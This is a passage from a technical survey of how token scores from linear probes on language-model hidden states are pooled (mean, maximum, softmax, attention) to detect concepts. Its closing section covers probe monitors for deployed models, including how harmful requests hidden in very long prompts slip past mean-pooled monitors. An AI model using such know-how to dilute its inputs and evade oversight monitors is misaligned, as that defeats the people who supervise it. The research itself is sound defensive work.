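| 4, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the rolling rule ranks the second text higher, because it gives a higher score when high-scoring tokens are next to each other. This is useful for concepts that take a phrase or a sentence to express. In the earlier example of 1.5σ on 20 neighbouring tokens, neither the mean nor the maximum did very well. A rolling mean over 20 tokens has noise of 0.22σ, so the window that covers the signal is 6.7 standard deviations above the noise, and the AUROC exceeds 0.999.

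However, the window length has to suit the concept. A single token with an extra 6σ raises the average of a 20-token window by only 1.3 standard deviations of that average, and the highest average among several hundred windows of pure noise will often exceed this. A top-k average is safer if the evidence is scattered, for example if a writer puts insults in several different paragraphs.

### Two operations called max pooling

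The entry-by-entry maximum, which papers also call max pooling, first computes

z_k = max_j h_jk

and then w·z + b. Unlike with the mean, this gives a different result from combining the token scores.

The three hidden states in the earlier example are (2, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 3). With w = (0.8, 0.5), their token scores are 1.1, 0.5 and 2.3. Max aggregation takes the largest score and adds b = −0.3, which gives 2.0. Taking the maximum of each entry instead gives (2, 3), which is not the hidden state of any token in the text, and the probe's score for it is 2.8.

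Negative weights make the difference worse. With w = (0.8, −0.5), the highest token score is 2.1, from the first token. The entry-by-entry maximum is still (2, 3), which scores 0.1 before adding b because it takes its second entry from the third token, where that entry counts most against the concept. A trained probe usually has many negative weights, so this happens often.

The entry-by-entry maximum also cannot separate the two refund letters, since both give (1, 1). Its result depends on the coordinates used for the hidden states. If we rotate the hidden states and the weight vector together, every token score stays the same, and so does the highest score, but the maximum of each entry changes. The entry-by-entry maximum makes most sense when each entry means something by itself, which is rarely true of raw hidden states.

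### A probe trained on averages and used with the maximum

A probe trained on averaged hidden states can be scored by the maximum of its token scores at test time without new training, but it can then fail even if it is very good with the mean.

Suppose each hidden state has two entries, and both are higher by 0.2 in positive texts. The first entry has noise with standard deviation 1, independent from token to token. The second has noise with standard deviation 0.1, the same for every token in a text. After averaging over 400 tokens, the noise has standard deviation 0.05 in the first entry and still 0.1 in the second, so Fisher's discriminant gives the first entry four times the weight of the second. On single tokens, where the first entry is ten times as noisy as the second, the same method would give the second entry 100 times the weight of the first.

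When the probe's weights are fitted to averages, the mean of a text's token scores has an AUROC of 0.999, but the maximum has only about 0.68. Fitting the weights to single tokens raises the maximum's AUROC to about 0.92. Training on averages favours directions in which noise cancels over a text, but the maximum is the score of a single token, so its noise does not cancel.

The threshold also has to change, since the highest score in a text is usually far above the average.

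One could instead apply the training penalty to the maximum score, so that the probe is trained the same way it is used. But the penalty on positive texts is then no longer convex in w, so the optimiser can get stuck in a poor local minimum, and at each step a text affects the weights only through its current top token. When the training data mark which tokens express the concept, researchers can avoid both problems by training on those tokens directly.

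### Concepts with known locations

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, trained probes on labelled tokens of this kind. They argue that the highest token scores, which they call SuperActivators, are the most reliable evidence of a concept, and they offer a mathematical explanation of how these scores separate from the rest.

The account considers one attention head that both attends and writes along a concept direction. It changes the score s_i of token i to

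s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j

where the attention weight α_ij is proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j). The number γ sets how strongly high-scoring tokens attend to each other, and λ sets how much the head adds. A token that already scores high attends mainly to other high-scoring tokens, so its own score increases more than that of an average token.

Suppose that eight of ten tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. One application of the head changes these scores to 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the lowest and middle scores grows from 1 to 1.27, and the gap between the middle and highest scores grows from 1 to 1.39.

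Goldberg and colleagues prove that without noise, every gap grows by a factor 1 + λγV, where V is an average of the variance of the scores, weighted by attention. They also show that gaps near the top grow faster than gaps lower down wherever this attention-weighted distribution has a long tail towards high scores. This advantage fades with repeated application, and in the example, the second application multiplies both gaps by about 1.6. After enough applications, nearly all attention from high-scoring tokens goes to the highest one, so they all receive almost the same addition and the ratios between their scores approach 1. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers and too much noise for this levelling to dominate.

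Experiments support parts of the account. Every model tested had at least one suitable head for each concept, with a median of six. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing such heads reduced the gap between the top 5% of scores and the middle scores more than removing random heads did.

The theory explains why the top scores separate from the rest, but Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain where the first long tail comes from. It also applies to any set of token scores, so in a text without the concept, the same head would widen the gap between an accidental high score and the others. Only measurements can therefore show that the top scores are reliable.

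In their main measurements, Goldberg and colleagues compared ways of detecting a concept with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The texts are school essays with labelled counterclaims and rebuttals, customer reviews of the operating system El Capitan with labelled topics such as "download", and Reddit comments with labelled emotions. The images come from COCO, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and small image patches are used in place of tokens. For each concept and rule, they chose the layer and threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data. The table shows F1 on the test data.

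| Data | Last token | Mean, trained on tokens | Mean, trained on averages | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Software reviews | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Reddit comments | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| COCO images | 0.36 | 0.67 | – | 0.83 |

The maximum beats the mean by 0.13 to 0.18, with margins of error of 0.03 or less on each figure. But the study uses weights trained on individual tokens for both rules, which puts the mean at a disadvantage. The study's misleadingly named "CLS" rule is a fairer comparison for text, where it averages the token vectors and trains a separate concept vector on the averages. This makes it much closer to a normal mean-aggregated probe. (For images, the rule uses a real marker token, so that cell in the table is empty.) The maximum beats this rule on text by 0.09 to 0.12, a lead about a third smaller than its lead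 over the mean.

That is still a large lead, but the data favour the maximum. All the concepts have a location, such as a sentence in an essay or a patch of a photograph, and the token-trained probes learned from those locations. Someone who only knows that a whole letter is hostile could not train a probe this way. For the Reddit data, Goldberg and colleagues had GPT-4o surround each emotional comment with neutral text to dilute the signal. The results are good evidence about detecting a local concept with location labels, but little evidence about concepts such as formality.

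The study also shows that most individual token scores are unreliable. In a set of photographs labelled by material and surface, only about 40% of the patches that showed the concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it, even at the best depth. Yet most images with the concept contained at least one patch that scored above that level. For most concepts, detection with the maximum worked best when only the top 5–10% of scores from labelled tokens exceeded the threshold. A fixed setting of 10% beat the strongest competing method on seven of eight datasets, so the result does not depend on careful tuning of the threshold.

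### Whether a concept is present, and how much of it

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (August 2026), Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand studied sentences about companies from annual reports, sustainability reports and news articles. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of the three ESG subjects (environmental, social and governance). The researchers placed each sentence in a prompt with a question about the subject, trained one linear probe per layer, and combined the layers' scores with a logistic regression.

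They compared the last token, the mean and the entry-by-entry maximum. On social sentences, the maximum had the highest accuracy in all four models, averaging 92.1%, against 91.4% for the mean and 90.6% for the last token. It also gave the best single result on governance sentences. On environmental sentences, the last token gave the best single result, but the maximum had a slightly higher average across the three smaller models, at 94.7%, against 94.6% for the last token and 94.2% for the mean.

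These differences are small, given that each accuracy has a margin of error of about one percentage point. A single sentence also leaves little room for dilution, though the prompt may have caused some. The method as described pools over the whole prompt, including a fixed question that is often longer than the sentence, and the hidden states of the question's tokens differ between examples only through attention.

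The mean probe was also less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven versions of the prompt for the governance probe. Depending on the model, the last-token probe's accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points across the versions, while the mean probe's varied by only 0.6 to 2.4. This makes sense because changing the final words of a prompt directly changes the last token's hidden state, but changes only a few of the terms in an average.

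They then built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the subject, and checked whether a paragraph's score rose with the number of such sentences. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that it always did. The mean probe had correlations of 0.82 to 0.93. The researchers also tested the maximum in six combinations of model and subject.

| Subject and model | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
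| Social, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Social, Qwen-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Social, Qwen-3-14B | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Governance, Gemma-4-31B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Governance, Qwen-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Governance, Qwen-3-14B | 0.84 | 0.70 |

So the mean tracked the amount better in five of the six, even though the maximum had been at least as accurate on the validation sentences in all five. The derivation predicts this, because each additional token with the signal raises the average by another δ/n, but once one token scores high, further ones barely raise the maximum. The mean is the better choice for measuring how much of a report concerns the environment, but probably not for finding a single admission of bribery.

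The paragraphs are artificial because their sentences come from different documents. The probes were also trained only on single sentences. Hazenoot and colleagues point out that no human has graded real paragraphs for how much of each subject they contain.

### Maximum values of sparse features

Taking the maximum of each entry works better when each entry corresponds to something recognisable and is usually zero. Researchers can produce such entries with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Ideally, a feature is active only where the text has a particular property, such as mentioning a weapon.

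Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, built probes from such features at OpenAI. Their autoencoder, trained on hidden states from OpenAI's GPT-4o, had about 512,000 features, of which an average of 64 were active at each token. Tillman and Mossing trained a probe as follows.

1. Compute the features for every token of each training text.
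2. For each feature, keep its highest value in the text.
3. Compare the average of these values between positive and negative texts, and keep the features that differ most. About 1,000 worked well.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the values of those features.

They tested the method on harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions, and film-review sentiment. It outperformed probes on raw hidden states. When they had enough computing power to run the model again, they preferred to add a question about the concept to the text and probe the raw hidden states after the question.

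The maximum suits these features because an inactive feature is exactly zero. In a 400-token text, noise alone brings the maximum of ordinary token scores to about 3σ, while a feature that stays inactive throughout a harmless text has a maximum of 0. If the feature is 2 at one token and 0 elsewhere, its maximum is 2 and its mean is 0.005. A classifier could in principle use the mean, but it would need a weight 400 times as large, and regularisation penalises large weights. However, real features sometimes activate in the wrong place, and taking the maximum preserves those errors.

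It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from sparse autoencoder features and how much from taking the maximum over tokens. Tillman and Mossing report that two earlier groups found little or no benefit from sparse autoencoders in many settings unless they used the maximum. This suggests that the aggregation method matters a lot, but separating the two effects would require testing probes on raw hidden states that also use a well-trained maximum of token scores.

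Tillman and Mossing also tried averaging hidden states after scaling each to length 1. They say this did substantially worse than using the last token, but they give no figures. Agarwal found the two methods almost equal. Differences in the data could explain this. Agarwal's passages mostly have a consistent style or subject, while a conversation may contain one violent sentence among many harmless ones. Some of the OpenAI texts also ended with a yes-or-no question that the model was about to answer, which favours the last token.

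### Why the studies disagree

The maximum has also done worse than other methods in several comparisons. In Agarwal's benchmark, the entry-by-entry maximum did worse than the mean. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the maximum of the token scores did worse than the last token. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests on high-stakes conversations, the maximum was not the best rule.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how widely each concept is spread through the text. Academic tone affects most sentences of a 400-token passage, so each token adds a little evidence, as in the example with 0.2σ on every token. A counterclaim, however, may take up only one sentence of an essay. Averaging should therefore work better for widely spread concepts and the maximum for local ones, and the results broadly fit this pattern.

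The rest may come from how each study took the maximum. Agarwal took the largest value of each raw hidden-state entry over passages of several hundred tokens. Hazenoot and colleagues did the same without losing accuracy, but their prompts were built around one sentence and had fewer tokens to mix. Sadeghi and Becker took the maximum of token scores instead, but they computed the directions from last tokens, which put the maximum at a disadvantage.

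Guessing from the text alone how local a concept is can also go wrong, so it is better to plot the token scores of some validation texts. According to Tillman and Mossing, earlier studies found that models gather information about sentiment at punctuation marks and certain nouns, and that information about truthfulness is strongest at the tokens that state the exact answer. A model might therefore concentrate much of a film review's sentiment at a few commas, even if a reader would say it runs through the whole review.

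A more direct experiment would add increasing amounts of neutral text to one set of passages and train a separate probe for each pooling rule. If the noise is mostly independent and attention spreads little of the signal, the mean's separation should halve each time the length quadruples, while the maximum's should barely change. If the mean's separation falls much more slowly than that, attention is probably part of the reason. Goldberg and colleagues' padded Reddit comments would be convenient to start with.

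## Learned token weights in place of equal weights

Averaging gives every token the same weight, while taking the maximum gives all the weight to one token. Either choice requires someone to guess before training how a concept is spread through a text. A probe can instead learn during training how to compute the weights from the hidden states. The two common designs are the softmax probe and the attention probe.

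### From token scores to token weights

A softmax probe computes the usual token scores s_j = θ·h_j, where θ is the probe's weight vector, and turns them into weights:

a_j = exp(s_j/φ) / Σ_i exp(s_i/φ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the score of the text is Σ_j a_j s_j. McKenzie and colleagues write this as softmax(Aθ/φ)ᵀAθ, where each row of A is a hidden state. The temperature φ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. For example, a text of four tokens with scores of 0, 1, −1 and 4 has a mean score of 1 and a maximum of 4.

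| φ | Weights of the four tokens | Score of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.93 | 3.76 |
| 5 | 0.19, 0.23, 0.16, 0.42 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26 | 1.04 |

As φ grows, every s_j/φ approaches 0 and the weights approach 1/n, which gives the mean. As φ shrinks towards 0, the token with the highest score gets all the weight, which gives the maximum. A value of φ means little without the length of θ, because doubling θ has the same effect on the weights as halving φ. Training can therefore sharpen the weights by making θ longer.

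An attention probe uses one vector to set the weights and another to score the tokens:

softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀAθ_v

Here θ_q is the query and θ_v is the value vector. If the query is zero, every token has a query score of 0, so every weight is 1/n and the result is a mean-aggregated probe with weights θ_v. If θ_q = θ_v/φ, the result is a softmax probe.

If the value scores in the example stay at 0, 1, −1 and 4 and the query scores are 0, 0, 2 and 0, the weights are 0.10, 0.10, 0.71 and 0.10, and the text scores −0.23. A softmax probe could not produce this score, because it always gives more weight to higher value scores, so its result never falls below the mean of the value scores. An attention probe can give most of the weight to a token that counts against the concept, such as "fictional" in a request for a violent story.

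Strictly speaking, neither design is a linear probe, because the weights depend on the hidden states. But once the weights are known, scoring the weighted average of the hidden states gives the same result as taking the weighted average of their scores.

Length still matters a little. For one token to receive half the weight, its query score has to exceed that of the other n − 1 tokens by ln(n − 1), which is 1.1 for four tokens and 6.0 for 400. The required gap grows slowly, but it can become a serious problem with a million tokens.

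### What moves a probe away from equal weights

Write v_j for the value score θ_v·h_j and s for the score of the whole text. A small change in the query changes s at the rate

∂s/∂θ_q = Σ_j a_j (v_j − s) h_j

With a zero query, this is the covariance within the text between the hidden states and the value scores. Call it c_i for text i. Plain gradient descent on the logistic penalty then moves the query in the direction

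Σ_i (y_i − p_i) c_i

where y_i is the label and p_i the predicted probability. If c_i is the same for every text, this sum is zero, because a well-fitted constant b makes the errors y_i − p_i add up to zero. The slope then gives training no reason to leave the mean.

Learned weights should help when token scores vary differently within positive texts than within negative ones. This happens when the concept is a threat in one token, because the highest-scoring tokens of threatening letters have something in common that those of harmless letters lack. A formal tone that raises every token score by the same amount does not create such a difference, because it leaves the covariance unchanged.

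The formula also shows how training can get stuck. If one token has nearly all the weight, s is close to that token's value score and every other a_j is close to zero, so the sum is also close to zero. A probe that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token therefore gets very little training signal to correct it.

### Several heads, position and cost

EleutherAI published an attention probe with several heads. Each head k has its own query q_k and value vector v_k, and the probe adds up their results:

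s = Σ_k Σ_j a_jk (v_k·h_j), with a_jk proportional to exp(q_k·h_j + m_k j)

The learned number m_k is a position bias that shifts weight toward later tokens if it is positive and toward earlier ones if it is negative. With a zero query and a long text, m_k = 1 gives the last token 63% of the weight and m_k = 3 gives it 95%. As m_k goes to infinity, the probe becomes a last-token probe.

Several heads are useful because each can measure something different. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the worst insult in a letter gives about the same score for one insult as for five. A second head with nearly equal weights can measure how much of the letter is insulting.

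For hidden states with 8,192 entries, a mean or softmax probe has 8,192 weights, not counting the constant. An attention probe with one head has 16,384, and EleutherAI's version with eight heads would have 131,080. The attention probe adds very little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that theirs takes 16,384 operations per token, twice as many as the mean. As with the mean, a monitor needs to keep only running totals. For each head, it keeps one total of exp(query score) × value score and another of exp(query score), then divides the first by the second.

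### Earlier uses of learned weights

The idea came from multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a whole collection rather than to its individual members. A pathologist may label a tissue image as cancerous without marking which patches contain the cancer. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) classified such collections using a weighted average of their members, and computed the weights with a small network followed by a softmax. A text with one label and many tokens is the same kind of problem. But the tokens' hidden states already contain information about each other, whereas a typical multiple-instance network processes each patch separately.

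The earliest attention probe EleutherAI knows of is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It had one head and was a minor part of that study of sparse autoencoders. When it was added as an alternative to the last-token probes, probes on sparse autoencoder features came out ahead less often. Learned weights in probing are probably older, since *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes its attention probe as a simplified version of a method from 2019.

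### Concepts that depend on the whole conversation

McKenzie and colleagues compared six aggregation rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. They trained the probes on hidden states from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using synthetic messages generated by GPT-4o, and tested them on about 6,500 examples from six outside datasets. The datasets covered conversations with assistants, tool use, medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test data. The researchers checked samples by hand and found good agreement with its labels, but the probes may still have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes.

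Attention, softmax (with φ = 5) and the mean performed best, with only small differences between them. The last token did poorly throughout. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best rules on one medical dataset, where single words may decide the label. The researchers chose attention for their later experiments because it had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95. Softmax scored slightly higher on the test data, so these results give little reason to prefer one over the other.

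The amount of training data mattered more. The mean was the strongest of the three with small training sets, and attention and softmax overtook it only with more examples. But further training on as few as 32 examples from the intended use improved the attention and softmax probes, and with more of these examples they beat Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same job.

Without that extra training, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The probe's rate is too low for a monitor that blocks users by itself. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B classified only the 40% of cases with the least certain probe scores, the combination performed as well as using Llama alone on all cases.

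Bajwa and Poesio later repeated part of this comparison on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On test messages resembling the training data, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.996 and the mean probe 0.993. On real conversations the order reversed, with 0.774 for the mean and 0.755 for attention, while the two last-token probes scored about 0.69. The gap between attention and the mean on real conversations is roughly the margin of error on either figure, so it doesn't show that the mean is better, but the extra weights didn't improve detection there.

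One possible reason is that Bajwa and Poesio removed the chat template's tokens before pooling. These made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were the same in both classes. An attention probe can learn to ignore such tokens, but deleting them before averaging has the same benefit without training.

They also found little use for learned weights in detecting deception, where a mean probe had the highest score on both outside test sets.

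### Concepts with a particular location

Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy test had the opposite result. In the test, a supposed professor states a belief and asks for the assistant's opinion, and the assistant either repeats a false claim or states the truth. The replies follow a template, "I believe the city of Bishkek is in ...", so nearly all the difference between the two classes is in the last word or two.

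Here the last-token and attention probes led. On new questions about arithmetic, the best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.879, and the two mean probes came last. In one example, the attention probe put 0.38 of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer, where an average over a dozen tokens would have given it about 0.08. The last token did this job at least as well without any learned token weights, because the answer was always at the end. (The researchers did not check how well the probes told sycophantic agreement from agreement with a true claim, so some of these scores may reflect agreement in general.)

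Often nobody knows in advance whether the mean or the last token will work better on a dataset. EleutherAI tested both, along with attention probes, at three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. The mean generally did better on MOSAIC, a collection of datasets that includes news topics, bank customers' questions, biographies and computer code, while the last token generally did better on a collection from the 2023 study Neurons in a Haystack.

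A single attention head gave mixed results against the mean on MOSAIC but beat it on the Haystack data. Going from one head to two improved accuracy about as much as going from two to eight. With eight heads, attention mostly beat the mean on MOSAIC but was not clearly better than the last token on the Haystack data.

The attention probe sometimes did worse than the last-token probe, even though it could have copied that probe exactly by learning a very large position bias. Training doesn't always find a good rule, even when the probe can represent it. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly perform about as well as whichever of the two simpler rules suits the dataset, so using one reduces the risk of choosing the wrong rule.

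The gap was much larger for images. Savietto and colleagues trained probes to detect one of 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as a red square, in pictures that could contain around 40 other objects. They used three vision-language models, each of which represents an image as 256 vectors, and trained the probes on those vectors.

| Model | Mean probe, test accuracy | Learned weights, test accuracy |
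|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 73.2% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.8% | 98.7% |

The better design is called an attention probe, but it uses the same direction to compute the token weights and the scores, so it is a softmax probe with a trained scale and offset on its output.

The task is unusually hard for a probe on averaged hidden states. A red square may occupy only a few of the 256 positions, and which ones varies from picture to picture. Savietto and colleagues also found that the models represent colour and shape along nearly independent directions, so a picture of a red circle and a blue square may have almost the same average as one of a red square and a blue circle, as with the two refund letters.

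The mean probe was probably also poorly fitted. It had 3,584 to 4,096 weights, depending on the model, but only about 1,100 training images per concept, so it should have separated those images almost perfectly. It reached only 74–90% on them. Either the optimiser stopped early or the averaged vectors vary in far fewer directions than they have entries. Nobody knows how much of the gap a better solver would have closed.

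### Gains from more than token weights

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, report large gains from learned weights for text, although their probes combine layers as well as tokens. The probes reduce the hidden states at each layer to one vector, then combine the vectors from all layers and apply a linear classifier. The paper compares three ways of doing both steps.

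- Direct pooling takes the mean or the entry-by-entry maximum, whichever did better on validation data.
- The scoring gate computes tanh(w·h) for each token and turns the results into weights with a softmax.
- Multi-head self-attention first lets the tokens exchange information, as in a layer of the model itself, and then pools them.

The table gives the results with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as F1 for the three safety tests and accuracy for the others, both in per cent.

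| Test | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat: toxic prompts | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat, after training on WildGuardMix | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| WildGuardMix: harmful prompts | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| IMDB: long film reviews | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| SST-2: short film reviews | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Emotion: several classes | 69.2 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
| Added weights (approx.) | 3,000 | 100,000 | 35 million |

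The order is the same in every row, and it also held for two other models on ToxicChat. The gains are smallest on long film reviews, which fits the idea that long reviews repeat their verdicts. They are larger when the training and test data come from different sources, so the extra weights did not simply overfit the training data. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset, which should have given each design a fair chance.

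It is less clear whether the gains came from choosing the right tokens. The tanh limits every query score to between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In a text of 400 tokens, one token can receive at most about 1.8% of the weight. That is well above an equal share of 0.25%, but the gate cannot put most of the weight on one toxic word in a long text. It may instead make many small adjustments, such as reducing the weight of the first token.

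Learned layer weights may matter as much as learned token weights. Direct pooling learns no layer weights, so it can't learn to give less weight to the input vectors, which contain no context. An experiment with learned token weights at one fixed layer would separate the two effects. The self-attention probe also computes new combinations of tokens, so its results provide little evidence about simple token weights.

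Something similar applies to *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, which trained small language models on simple stories and probed them for each story's topic, theme, style and narrative features. Its appendix says that plain averages did poorly, perhaps because they could not filter out uninformative tokens. Softmax weights often fixed on a single token, as one might expect if training gets stuck once one weight dominates. The best rule by far was a weighted pool without a softmax:

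z = (1/n) Σ_j (p·h_j) h_j

where p is a learned vector. These weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. With a linear classifier w on top, the score is

w·z = (1/n) Σ_j (p·h_j)(w·h_j)

This is the average of a product of two token scores, so besides choosing tokens, the rule can detect when two properties occur in the same token. In the example of the two refund letters, p = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) give 0.5 for the letter with annoyance about the refund and 0 for the other, although the two letters have identical averages. The large training set makes such a flexible rule easier to fit. The researchers give no accuracy figures for this comparison, so its importance is hard to judge.

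### Learned weights and steering

A more accurate probe does not necessarily give a better direction for steering. Savietto and colleagues used each probe to edit an image's vectors, replacing the direction for one object, such as a red square, with the direction for another, such as a blue triangle. They counted an edit as successful if the model then reported the new object, no longer reported the old one, and still recognised a third, unedited object.

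| Source of the direction | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with learned weights | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean probe | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Probe with learned weights, restricted | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Mean probe, restricted | 37.8% | 3.0% | 20.8% |
| Average of vectors from images of the object | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The mean probe's directions steered better than those of the probe with learned weights in all three models, although the difference on InternVL was negligible. The researchers then restricted the directions to ten dimensions shared by all 36 concepts, a number that fits six colours and six shapes varying independently. With this restriction, the probe with learned weights did better on two of the three models. Its original directions apparently mixed useful information with components that helped to separate the training images but had little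 effect on the model.

Bajwa and Poesio found no such disadvantage in text. They asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour and measured how far each direction shifted its answer. On real high-stakes conversations, at the strongest setting, the attention probe's direction moved the answer by 0.68 of the gap between the classes, compared with 0.32 for logistic regression on averages and 1.34 for the difference of means. For sycophancy, the attention direction was the best of the three. However, the model's own writing hardly changed in most of these tests, so the results are evidence only about how it judges transcripts.

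### When the extra parameters pay

Learned weights seem worth trying when a concept occupies a small part of the text, its location varies, and there are enough labelled examples to learn to locate it. If the evidence is always in the last few words, a last-token probe is simpler. If the evidence is spread throughout the text, the mean probably does about as well and is safer with few examples.

A sensible first step is to fit a mean probe well on text without template tokens, and then try a softmax probe, which adds no trained weights if φ is fixed. For an attention probe, it is good practice to initialize the query at zero, as EleutherAI does, because training then starts from equal token weights. A penalty on the query's norm also keeps the weights close to equal unless unequal weights fit the data sufficiently better.

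Learned and equal token weights should be compared on texts from a different source than the training data. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored higher than the equal-weight probe on high-stakes messages similar to its training data but lower on real conversations, so testing only on similar messages would have favoured the wrong probe for real conversations.

### Reading the weights as an explanation

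An attention probe gives every token a weight, which shows how much the token mattered to the verdict but not which way it counted. In one request described by McKenzie and colleagues, "jammer" had a high value score, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest query scores, which determine the weights, and the probe classified the request as low-stakes. The weights alone would not show that those two words had counted against a warning.

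The product a_j v_j is more informative, because these products add up exactly to the score. Even so, it does not tell us what would happen without the token. If we leave token j out of the weighted average, the others share its weight and the score changes by

a_j (s − v_j) / (1 − a_j)

In the four-token example, the third token has a weight of 0.71 and a value score of −1, so it contributes −0.71. Leaving it out raises the overall score s by 1.90, from −0.23 to 1.67. Removing a token whose value score equals s would change nothing, even if its weight were 0.9.

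This calculation shows only how each token contributes to the probe's score, since the remaining hidden states may still contain information from the omitted token. A better test is to change the text and run the model again. McKenzie and colleagues did this with a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. The probe flagged the message but stopped when they removed the word "emergency", which is good evidence that the word caused that false alarm.

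Interpreting layer weights requires the same caution. When Meyoyan and Del Corro's scoring gate misclassified toxic prompts as harmless, its layer weights resembled those for harmless prompts. Because the weights help determine the classification, some resemblance is to be expected whatever caused the error, though it may also show that the hidden states were unusual.

The weights are most useful for suggesting what to test. EleutherAI found that its single-head probe on a dataset of biographies gave high weight to words related to gender. If the probe is meant to predict occupation, this would be a reason to suspect that it relies on stereotypes. One could test this by swapping "he" and "she" in the biographies, running the model again and seeing whether the predictions change.

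## Very long inputs and monitors for deployed models

A company that offers a language model to the public may want to check every conversation for dangerous requests. Having a second language model read everything works but is expensive. The first such system at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A probe avoids most of this cost because it uses hidden states that the protected model has already computed to answer.

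*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computation needed to monitor a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state. A linear probe that reads every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe's score is also ready almost as soon as the model has processed the token, so the probe hardly delays the answer.

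Monitoring a deployed model is difficult because it receives inputs unlike the probe's training texts, and the biggest difference can be length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, while labelled examples of misuse are mostly short.

### Short training texts and inputs of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The training set contained 1,928 attack prompts and 1,206 harmless prompts, all shorter than 10,000 tokens, plus 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The researchers took hidden states from a layer halfway through the model, trained each type of probe from 100 random starts, and kept the one that did best on validation data.

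They then tested the probes on much longer inputs. The harmless long prompts combined ordinary coding requests with large amounts of public code, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, the harmful request was only a tiny part of the text. The researchers used no long prompts to train the probes or choose the threshold, except for one probe that they trained on long prompts for comparison. They chose the threshold using the weighting described earlier, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

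| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected for further tests) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

On long prompts, the mean probe flagged 0.87% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless prompts, so its output was almost useless for telling them apart. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every attack, but only because it flagged most prompts.

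The figures for missed attacks are imprecise because they seem to come from only about 231 attacks. Kramár and colleagues removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, and nearly all the percentages they report are whole multiples of 1/231. If so, the selected probe missed seven attacks and the moving average missed four, which is not a meaningful difference. The false alarm rates of 13.55% and 1.23% come from 812 prompts, so they correspond to 110 and 10 false alarms.

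### Why the mean misses and the maximum overreacts

A calculation explains both failures. As before, suppose that token scores have independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that a harmful request is 30 tokens long and raises the score of each of those tokens by 6σ, or 180σ in total.

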